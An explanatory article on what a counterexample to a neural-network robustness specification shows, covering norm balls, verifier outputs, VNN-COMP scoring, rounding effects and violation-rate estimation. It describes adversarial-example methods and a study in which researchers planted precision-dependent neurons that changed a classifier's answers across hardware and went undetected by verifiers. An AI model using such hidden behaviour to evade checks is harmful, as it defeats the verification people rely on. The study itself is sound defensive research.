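# What one counterexample to a robustness specification shows, and what it leaves open about danger

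## What is a robustness specification, and what counts as a counterexample?

A robustness specification is a precise statement that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in some defined set, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A counterexample is any input in that set that produces an unacceptable output, and a single one makes the specification false. Engineers often find counterexamples in image classifiers, malware detectors and robot controllers. A counterexample alone does not show how often the network fails, how much harm a failure does, or whether an attacker could exploit one.

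### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, computed in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a collection of examples.

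A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of handwritten digits. Each picture is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. The network turns the list into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. The input space is the set of all such lists. Most of them look like static, and the network assigns a digit to those too.

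In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a very small change to each image that would make the network misclassify it. They succeeded on every network and image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a method that needs much less computation. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. In their best-known example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Each pixel value was shifted by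 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

### Norm balls and local robustness

"A slightly different image" is too vague for a computer to check, so a specification needs a measure of distance, and researchers mostly use two. The $L_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

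$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of a given input $x$. Under $L_\infty$ the ball is a box, since each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the $L_\infty$ ball contains images in which every pixel has changed by 0.1, which are at an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 from $x$. The $L_2$ ball of radius 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 in one pixel if the others stay the same, or a change of about 0.0036 in every pixel. A counterexample to the $L_\infty$ specification can therefore lie far outside the set that the $L_2$ specification covers.

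With the distance fixed, local robustness at $x$ is the statement

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon:\quad \text{class}(f(x')) = \text{class}(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network and $p$ is 2 or $\infty$. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as any $x'$ that breaks this formula, which makes the term a synonym for "counterexample". Other writers use it more loosely, for any input that somebody has built to make a model err, and it helps to keep the two apart. The maker of an adversarial example may have no specification in mind. A counterexample always belongs to a particular specification, and it counts whether an attacker, a verifier or plain luck turned it up.

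The formula requires only that the class stay the same, so a network that labels the original panda image and everything else in the ball "gibbon" is locally robust there. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, rule this out by naming the desired class in advance and requiring its score to exceed every other class's score throughout the ball.

A counterexample need not be a mistake. Izza and Marques-Silva train a classifier with a single input on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The trained model classifies all five correctly and switches class at about 0.695. It puts the input 0.65 in class 0, so local robustness with radius 0.1 fails at the training point 0.7. But 0.65 was never labelled, and the model had to switch class somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 to fit the training data.

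Local robustness is one case of a general form that Liu and colleagues use for all the properties in their survey:

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the defined set of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input $x^*$ in $\mathcal{X}$ for which $f(x^*)$ is outside $\mathcal{Y}$. A terrible output on an input outside $\mathcal{X}$ does not refute the specification.

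### Why the specification is a stand-in

People need a driving system to avoid pedestrians, among other things. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody can write this requirement in the form above. The set $\mathcal{X}$ would have to contain all images with a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle, and there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Anyone who could reliably tell from the pixels whether and where a pedestrian appears would already have solved the perception problem the network is meant to solve. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats.

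Researchers check a proxy, a measurable statement that stands in for the requirement. The usual proxy is robustness in a norm ball, because it needs only a labelled image and a distance, not a description of pedestrians or cats. When the inputs already have a plain meaning, like the speeds and angles given to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, engineers can write conditions closer to what they care about. Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest a way to do this for images by drawing the scene with a simulator. The simulator's settings record where the pedestrians are, so the specification can range over those settings instead of the pixels, though it then covers pedestrians only as the simulator draws them.

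A specification can also define its set of inputs in ways other than a norm ball around a photograph. Some of the test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, involve small camera movements, and others involve text. For one text problem, the proposers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, encoded each version as 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the encodings. The network must assign every point in the box to the same class. But some points in the box may not encode a sentence anyone could write, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text.

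### Reachability specifications

When a network steers something, the requirement usually concerns where the whole system ends up. A reachability specification is a statement that a system starting from certain states never enters a set of unsafe ones. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $f(s_t)$ for the network's command, and let $g$ describe how the state changes under that command, so that $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t))$. With starting states $X_0$, unsafe states $A$ and a time horizon $T$, the specification is

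$$\text{for every } s_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } t \le T:\quad s_t \notin A.$$

This has the same form as before, with the starting state as the input and the whole sequence of states that follows as the output. A counterexample is a starting state from which the system enters $A$.

Computing exactly which states a system can reach is hard, so many methods compute a larger set that is sure to contain them all. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) contains a proof that uses such a set. If the larger set does not touch the unsafe set $A$, the system cannot reach an unsafe state, so it is safe. If the larger set does overlap $A$, the overlap may contain only states the system never reaches, in which case it is not a counterexample.

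The word "reachability" also has a narrower use. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) uses it for the problem of whether a single network has some permitted input with an output in a given set, with no time steps involved. In the competition report, the developers of the verifier CORA call checks on a network's outputs alone open-loop verification, which is the kind the competition tests. In closed-loop verification, the network controls something over time, such as a car that must keep a safe distance. One bad steering output refutes an open-loop specification even if the next output corrects it, but the closed-loop specification fails only if the car gets too close.

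### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample to it. By convention, the user gives it the negation of the specification, which describes a violation, and the verifier looks for an input that fits. SAT ("satisfiable") means that such an input exists, so the specification is false. That input is called the witness. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the specification holds. The verifier may also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves the specification undecided.

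Undecided cases are common enough to matter. The proposer of one set of test problems in the 2026 competition first ran a leading verifier on 60,000 robustness specifications, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of the runs timed out. Liu and colleagues add that a verifier that works with enlarged sets can report a violation when the specification holds. Such a report doesn't count as evidence of a violation until someone produces an input that violates the specification.

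The competition's rules follow from this. A correct proof and a correct counterexample earn 10 points each, an unanswered problem earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply the input, and the organisers check it by running the network on it once. An UNSAT answer has no equally quick check, and Ladner and colleagues list machine-readable proofs of UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. A last-minute bug made one unfinished entry, Agate, return invalid counterexamples, and the organisers counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers against it.

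Even the single run can be inconclusive, because computers round numbers. Earlier editions accepted witnesses that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so an input slightly outside the defined set could pass. One verifier could then prove a specification while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the set. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not use its answer to overturn another verifier's proof.

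The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, refuted 1,182 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and proved 1,982. The proposers chose the problems to test verifiers, so the share refuted, about a third, is not a failure rate for neural networks. One set consists of 50 problems built to have a counterexample and 50 built to have none. In another, the proposers hid counterexamples where standard attacks would struggle to find them.

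### A specification refuted by hand

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give an example small enough to check on paper. Their network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output. The desired property is that the output is at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{for every } (v_1, v_2) \in [0,1]\times[0,1]:\quad N(v_1,v_2) \ge 0.$$

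The verifier receives the negation of the property and searches the unit square for a point where $N(v_1,v_2) < 0$. At the corner $(1, 0)$, the first layer's weighted sums are $+5$ and $-1$. The ReLU keeps the 5 and replaces the $-1$ with 0, and the last layer combines 5 and 0 into an output of $-5$. The input is in the square and the output is negative, so the answer is SAT, with $(1,0)$ as the witness. The property is false, whatever the network outputs elsewhere in the square.

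Marzari and colleagues then point out that the SAT answer doesn't show how many such inputs there are, or how likely the network is to receive one in ordinary operation. They counted these inputs for this network and found that most of the square violates the property, but the single witness would have looked the same if the corner had been the only bad point. The example also leaves out danger, which they had no need to discuss. The network controls nothing, so an output of $-5$ hurts nobody and nobody gains by causing it.

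### Frequency, severity and exploitability

A counterexample thus leaves three quantities unknown, and each takes its own kind of evidence.

The frequency of violations can be measured over the defined set of inputs or over the inputs a deployed system receives. The first measure, the violation rate, is the share of inputs in the defined set that violate the specification, under a stated weighting. In the unit square, the natural choice is to weight all points equally. The second measure weights inputs by the system's operating distribution, which may give the bad region more weight than this or none at all.

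Severity is how much harm a violation causes if it occurs in use, which depends on what the network's output is used for. Labeling a panda as a gibbon is a nuisance in a photo album but might be more serious in a wildlife census.

Exploitability is whether a real adversary can find a violation, deliver it to the system and profit from it with acceptable effort and expense. It can be high even when the frequency of violations is close to zero. Albarghouthi describes a malware author who pads a malicious program with code that doesn't change what the program does, to get it past a neural detector. Ordinary files may never contain that padding, but this offers little protection because the attacker chooses the file.

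Over-reading a counterexample means inferring danger from it without further evidence on these quantities, for example by concluding that a product is unsafe because a verifier returned SAT. Under-reading means dismissing the counterexample without that evidence, for example because the input looks contrived or because years of testing never produced one like it. Either conclusion about the system may turn out to be right, but neither is justified until these quantities have been measured.

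## Why does one violating input refute the specification, and what exactly does it refute?

One exception is enough to refute a specification because the negation of a "for every" statement is a "there exists" statement:

$$\neg\,\bigl(\forall x' \in \mathcal{X}:\ f(x') \in \mathcal{Y}\bigr) \iff \exists x' \in \mathcal{X}:\ f(x') \notin \mathcal{Y}.$$

Anyone who has such an $x'$ can refute the specification by checking that it lies in $\mathcal{X}$ and running the network on it once. Proving the specification is harder because the proof has to cover all of $\mathcal{X}$, which a failed search for counterexamples doesn't do. Zhang and Sun (2024) note in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the share of test images on which an attack fails can overstate a classifier's robustness, since the attack may have missed a counterexample. They also note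 that the share on which a verifier finds a proof can understate it, since the verifier may give up on true specifications.

The statement that a counterexample refutes is not quite the requirement, though. Suppose people want a network to label correctly every image close to some photograph. Write $y$ for the photograph's label, $c(x')$ for the class the network predicts for a nearby image $x'$, and $t(x')$ for the true label of $x'$, meaning what people would say it shows. Then, with $x'$ ranging over the whole ball:

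- requirement: $c(x') = t(x')$
- assumption: $t(x') = y$
- specification: $c(x') = y$

The requirement and the assumption together imply the specification. If the specification is false, at least one of them is false too, but the logic doesn't determine which. At the violating input, either the network is wrong or the image no longer shows what the photograph showed. The specification also depends on a chosen radius and distance measure, and on the arithmetic the computer uses to compute $c(x')$.

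### The radius

Izza and Marques-Silva trained a one-input classifier that switches class at an input of about 0.6946. Around the training point 0.7, the specification is therefore true at a radius of 0.005 and false at 0.006. A counterexample refutes the specification at every radius large enough to include that input, but doesn't show whether the specification holds at smaller radii.

If the specification has to hold around every possible input, not just chosen ones, it fails at every radius, however small. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for any classifier on real-valued inputs that predicts more than one class. If the classifier puts two inputs in different classes, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. That line therefore contains two inputs, as close together as you like, with different predictions. The proof doesn't depend on how good the classifier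 is, so even a perfect one fails, and a counterexample to global robustness is no evidence against a classifier.

The further claim that any competition result declaring a network robust must be wrong seems too strong. A proof about one named photograph is still correct for that photograph, and the mistake would be to extend it to all inputs.

### Images whose label changes inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, into other digits without leaving the norm ball. Their program takes a test image, searches the images of other digits for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, and uses that match to alter the original within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand,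 using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the images that people now read as a different digit. At radius 0.4, a network with no defence against attacks gave the new digit 51% of the time. Those answers are correct, but they violate the specification, under which only the old digit is acceptable. Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to withstand adversarial changes, gave the new digit only 8% of the time, so it violated the specification less often but was wrong more often.

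A radius of 0.4 is very large when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but people also misread images from much smaller balls. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained an unusually robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, allowing no pixel value to change by more than 8/255, or about 0.03. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong.

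Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident human, still gave it the original label. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the classifier, because the altered image now clearly showed something from another class. The rest showed nothing clear.

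About 28% of these violations were not plain mistakes. The figure is rough, since the only human raters were three people from the research team. It probably doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, because Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. Even with a robust network, nearly three-quarters of the violations were errors on images that people could still read.

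Some violations are unavoidable for any classifier. Zhang and Sun start from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\,\bigr],$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class, like their photograph of an animal from behind that looks like a cat but could be a dog. Asking for robustness raises the minimum further. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, the specification around the cat requires the answer "cat" for both, and the specification around the dog requires "dog" for both. No classifier can satisfy the two together.

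Zhang and Sun use this to derive an upper limit on the share of inputs at which any classifier can be both correct and stable. They know the exact distribution of one synthetic dataset with two overlapping classes. For that dataset, the best possible ordinary accuracy is 91.46%, and the limit at radius 0.15 is 85.72%. A network they trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 they calculate a limit of 67.49%, but this is probably too low because here they had to estimate the distribution from the images. Ladner and colleagues report a network for which α,β-CROWN proved the specification at this radius on 66.04% of the 10,000 test images and timed out on another 658. If the specification holds for at least 146 of those 658, the network exceeds the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of the images at four times the radius,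 although this does not prove that the specification holds for those images.

Zhang and Sun also discuss the objection that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would make the Bayes error very small. They reply that photography and compression always lose information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, over a third of the images did not get a single consistent label. The cat-and-dog argument holds whatever the right percentage is.

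### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed program rounds its intermediate results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give small examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In single precision (32-bit), $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{24}+1$. In double precision (64-bit), the answer is 1. The order of operations matters too. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Hardware that splits a long sum into parallel parts may add the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

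A violation found in real arithmetic can disappear when someone runs the network. If the output breaks the condition by a tiny margin, rounding may push it back to the acceptable side. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware, so some violations were no longer there when the organisers checked them. The organisers published two sets of results that year, one of which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

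The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the defined set, and they also specify the software used to check it. The organisers ignore any output the verifier reported and recompute it from the input with one particular version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks, on an ordinary processor. This makes the competition's verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input extremely close to the boundary might get a different verdict on another machine.

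The counterexample may also be an input that an 8-bit image file cannot store. Such a file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 2/255 around an 8-bit image includes at most five of these levels for each pixel value, but the verifier searches the whole continuous range. If the counterexample falls between levels, rounding it to the nearest storable image may restore the correct class. When the radius is below 1/255, the ball contains only one 8-bit image, the original. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore treat one step between levels as the smallest radius worth considering for such inputs.

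Rounding can also create violations that a verifier doesn't detect. Szász and colleagues added neurons to an MNIST network that compute sums like the ones above and change the network's answers depending on the result. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten.

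All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed the change of behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. That hardest change did not occur in any of the environments tested, so its danger is only potential.

Szász and colleagues sabotaged these networks, so the results don't show that ordinary networks change this much from one machine to another. They do show that the specification of a deployed network is a separate statement from the one about real numbers. It covers every input in the set that the machine can represent and every output that the machine might produce for it. A violation in the deployed program refutes this statement even if the exact calculation gives an acceptable output, but a violation that occurs only in the exact calculation does not.

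### The distance measure

A counterexample in an $L_\infty$ ball may lie outside the $L_2$ ball, and neither distance is a very good measure of how different two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, both at the same $L_2$ distance from the original. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds barely visible random noise.

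*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes of equal $L_\infty$ size. Random noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation all leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth change produces an image of a different class. Any $L_\infty$ ball around the original photograph that includes one of these images includes all four.

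Their alternative measures how far a change moves the image towards photographs of other classes. Let $x$ be the image and $\delta$ the change, and let $\tilde{x}$ range over a set of reference photographs from the other classes, 50 from each. Then

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}.$$

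The numerator is the distance the change covers in the direction of $\tilde{x}$. A value of 1 means the image has moved halfway towards some photograph of another class. For the rose hip, the colour shift scores 0.38, the noise 0.82, the blur 1.30 and the class-changing alteration 3.16. A limit of 1 excludes the class-changing alteration, but it also excludes the blurred rose hip, which people can still recognise.

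Muthukumar and colleagues then tested six classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They first ran AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ radius of 16/255, then adjusted the altered images so that the changes were also small under the new measure. XCiT-L12 classified 4% of the images correctly before the adjustment and 17% after it, which moved it from last place to fifth. The best classifier, ConvNeXt-L, rose from 25% to 32%. So for about 13% of the images, XCiT-L12 failed under the first specification, but the adjusted attack found no failure under the second.

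Some improvement was likely, because the extra condition shrinks the set of permitted images. The attack also wasn't designed for the new measure, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that attacks adapted to a measure often find more failures.

An ideal distance would make every image with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem itself, because with it and one labelled example of each class, you could classify every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Muthukumar and colleagues have a version of their measure that never counts a correct classifier as fragile, but calculating it requires the true boundaries between the classes. The reference photographs approximate those boundaries. Real attackers need not keep to any of these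 distances.

### When the specification and the requirement disagree

A network can meet the requirement while violating the specification, or the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case of a network that satisfies its specification but fails the requirement. Other researchers had built a digit classifier and proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, it gives the correct label throughout the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.4. On 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered within that distance, the classifier gave the original digit 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but the classifier keeps giving the old answer after the digit has changed, and no search for counterexamples to this specification could reveal the problem.

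In the table, the requirement is that the network agrees with people on every image in the ball that people can label.

| | Requirement met | Requirement unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification true** | A clear CIFAR-10 photograph for which a verifier proves robustness at radius 2/255, where the changes are too faint to alter what people see | The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested at radius 0.4, which still answers "3" when the 3 has become a 5 |
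| **Specification false** | A ball that contains both a 3 and a 5, and a classifier that changes its answer exactly where people do | One of the 1,902 attacked photographs that people could still read and Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier got wrong |

A small ball leaves out many altered images that still show the same thing, so the network may get those wrong without violating the specification. A larger ball includes more of them but also takes in images that show something else, and the specification then requires wrong answers on those. Training a network to meet the specification can make it give more of these wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist $L_\infty$ attacks of increasing size and tested them on the images whose label had changed. Networks trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often. Training at a radius of 0.2 was enough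 to make a network do worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

When a verifier returns a counterexample, somebody has to look at it to find out whether the network was wrong. This is quick if the input is a picture of a digit, but it may be impossible if the input is a point in one of the competition's boxes of sentence encodings.

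## How common are violations once one has been found?

A counterexample shows that the violation rate is above zero. It usually shows little about how far above, because attacks and verifiers search for violations directly and can find very rare ones. To learn the rate, researchers either count the violating inputs or estimate their share from random samples. Either way, they have to choose how much weight each input gets.

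### The violating region around a witness

If a network's output changes gradually, a counterexample has nearby inputs that also violate the condition. Let $g(x)$ be the margin by which the output at $x$ satisfies the condition, negative where the condition fails. In Marzari and colleagues' example, the output of a two-input network should never be negative, so $g$ is the output itself.

Suppose the output misses the condition by a margin $m$ at the witness $x^*$, so that $g(x^*) = -m$. Suppose also that $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving the input a distance $r$ changes $g$ by at most $Lr$. Raising $g$ to zero then requires moving the input at least $m/L$, so every permitted input closer than $m/L$ to $x^*$ is also a violation. Any ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant. In the example, the output at the corner $(1,0)$ is $-5$, so that corner can't be the only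 violating point in the continuous square.

The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If the specification covers a ball of radius $R$, and the small ball around the witness lies entirely inside it, then

$$\text{violation rate} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{m}{LR}\right)^{d}.$$

If the small radius is a tenth of the large one, the small ball fills $10^{-5}$ of the large ball's volume for a network with 5 inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so for a network that takes these photographs as input, the fraction is $10^{-3072}$.

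The guaranteed share is even smaller if part of the small ball lies outside the defined set. Goodfellow and colleagues' method shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount, which puts the altered image at a corner of the $L_\infty$ ball, where only $1/2^d$ of the small ball lies inside the set.

This is only a minimum, and the true rate may be far higher. A verifier that always finds a violation when there is one will return SAT whether the rate is $10^{-3072}$ or 90%, so its answer doesn't help distinguish between them. A successful attack may be slightly better evidence, since large violating regions are probably easier to hit, but estimating a rate from it requires knowing how the attack performs on regions of different sizes.

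A violation found by random sampling is much more informative. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random and exactly one violates the specification, the natural estimate of the violation rate is 0.1%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.0025% to 0.56%.

### Counting all the violations

For a small enough network, a computer can find the violation rate exactly. Marzari and colleagues do this with an ordinary verifier and a procedure that keeps dividing the defined set:

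1. Search the region for an input that violates the condition. If there is none, the region's violation rate is 0.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that satisfies the condition. If there is none, the region's violation rate is 1.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, cut it into two equal halves and start again on each half.

The total number of violations is the sum of the sizes of the regions where every point violates the property. In the two-input example, each input has two decimal places, so the unit square becomes a grid of 101 by 101 points. Of these 10,201 points, 8,951 violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

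The procedure quickly becomes too slow. Even deciding whether a ReLU network has a single violation is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violations is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

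Their proof reuses an earlier translation of logical formulas into networks, in which the network has a violation exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues show that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count satisfying assignments, a problem known to be #P-complete.

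In experiments, the exact count of violations took more than three hours for each of three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. For similar networks with five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

### A lower bound from coin flips

Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, CountingProVe, follows one random path through the divisions instead of exploring them all. It first tries an exact count with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If that fails, it samples some violating inputs and cuts the region at their median along one dimension, so that roughly half of the violating inputs fall on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count.

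Suppose this takes $s$ cuts. Each violating input had a one-in-two chance of surviving each cut, so it is in the final region with probability $2^{-s}$. Multiplying the number of violations left by $2^s$ therefore gives the right total on average, wherever the cuts fell. CountingProVe also shrinks the result slightly, by a factor $2^{-\beta}$:

$$\text{estimate} = 2^{\,s-\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{violations in the final region}}{\text{all inputs in the original region}}.$$

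The average of this estimate is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. A single run therefore gives an estimate above the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. CountingProVe makes $t$ independent runs and reports the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all $t$ of them are. So the reported figure is a correct lower bound with probability at least

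$$1 - 2^{-\beta t}.$$

With the values used in the experiments, $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the confidence is $1 - 2^{-7}$, or about 99.2%. Running the same procedure on the inputs that satisfy the condition gives a lower bound on their share, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues state the same confidence for the two bounds together, but their argument guarantees only 98.4% for the pair, because either bound could fail.

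For the three two-input networks, the exact violation rates were 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes per network to compute an interval about 3 percentage points wide, and each interval contained the exact rate. The five-input networks took about two hours each.

An interval 3 points wide can distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 50%, but not one in a thousand from one in a billion. The guarantee also allows a lower bound that is correct but useless. If a region had only one violating input, the first coin flip would discard it half the time, and that run would return an estimate of zero. Over 350 runs, this would almost certainly happen at least once.

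### Uniform weighting and real use

These counts treat every point in the defined set as equally likely. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action, but this only works if the system's inputs are spread evenly over the set. If the two-input network received inputs only from the 12.3% of the square where the property holds, it would never violate the property in use. A network with a violation rate of 0.01% could fail every day if most of its inputs came from the small violating region.

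If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as it is under uniform weighting, the failure rate in use is at most $K$ times the violation rate. When the input is a few physical measurements, engineers may be able to justify a modest $K$. If the defined set is all possible images, $K$ is enormous, because nearly all of them look like static, which a camera would almost never produce.

Software engineers know that a conventional program's failure rate also depends on how the program is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They add that nobody knew how to use failure data from one environment to predict a program's reliability in a different one.

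### Random tests without a failure

The simplest way to estimate a rate under any chosen weighting is to draw inputs from it and run the network on them. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

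If 10,000 draws contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.03%. This is consistent with a verifier finding a counterexample to the same specification. Together, the two results put the rate above zero and probably below 0.03%.

Very low rates need very long tests. To get the bound down to one in a billion takes three billion clean draws. Littlewood and Strigini do a similar calculation for a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

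$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program could accept a shorter test, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons.

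Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there's no limit to how much worse the new fault could make the program. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time and see no failure from that fix. The same caution seems right for a network retrained on its counterexamples, because retraining changes the weights and can change the output on any input.

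### Estimating very small rates

Sampling can estimate much lower violation rates if it works towards the violations in stages. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a method physicists had used since the 1950s to estimate the chance of rare events. The method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the specification and reaches zero when it does. For a classifier, this score can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class.

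The program draws 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and sets a threshold at the score that only the top tenth exceed. It keeps that tenth and copies them until there are 10,000 inputs again. Then it moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the threshold. This produces a fresh sample from the top tenth, and the program repeats the process with a higher threshold. When the threshold reaches zero, multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the violation rate. For example, six rounds that each kept a tenth of the inputs, followed by a final round in which 40% were violations, would give $0.1^6 \times 0.4$, or four in ten million.

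Webb and colleagues tested this on a network that takes six numbers describing two cars' paths and predicts whether they will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties for this network, and exact verifiers can show that 172 have counterexamples. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found violations of 164 of those 172. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

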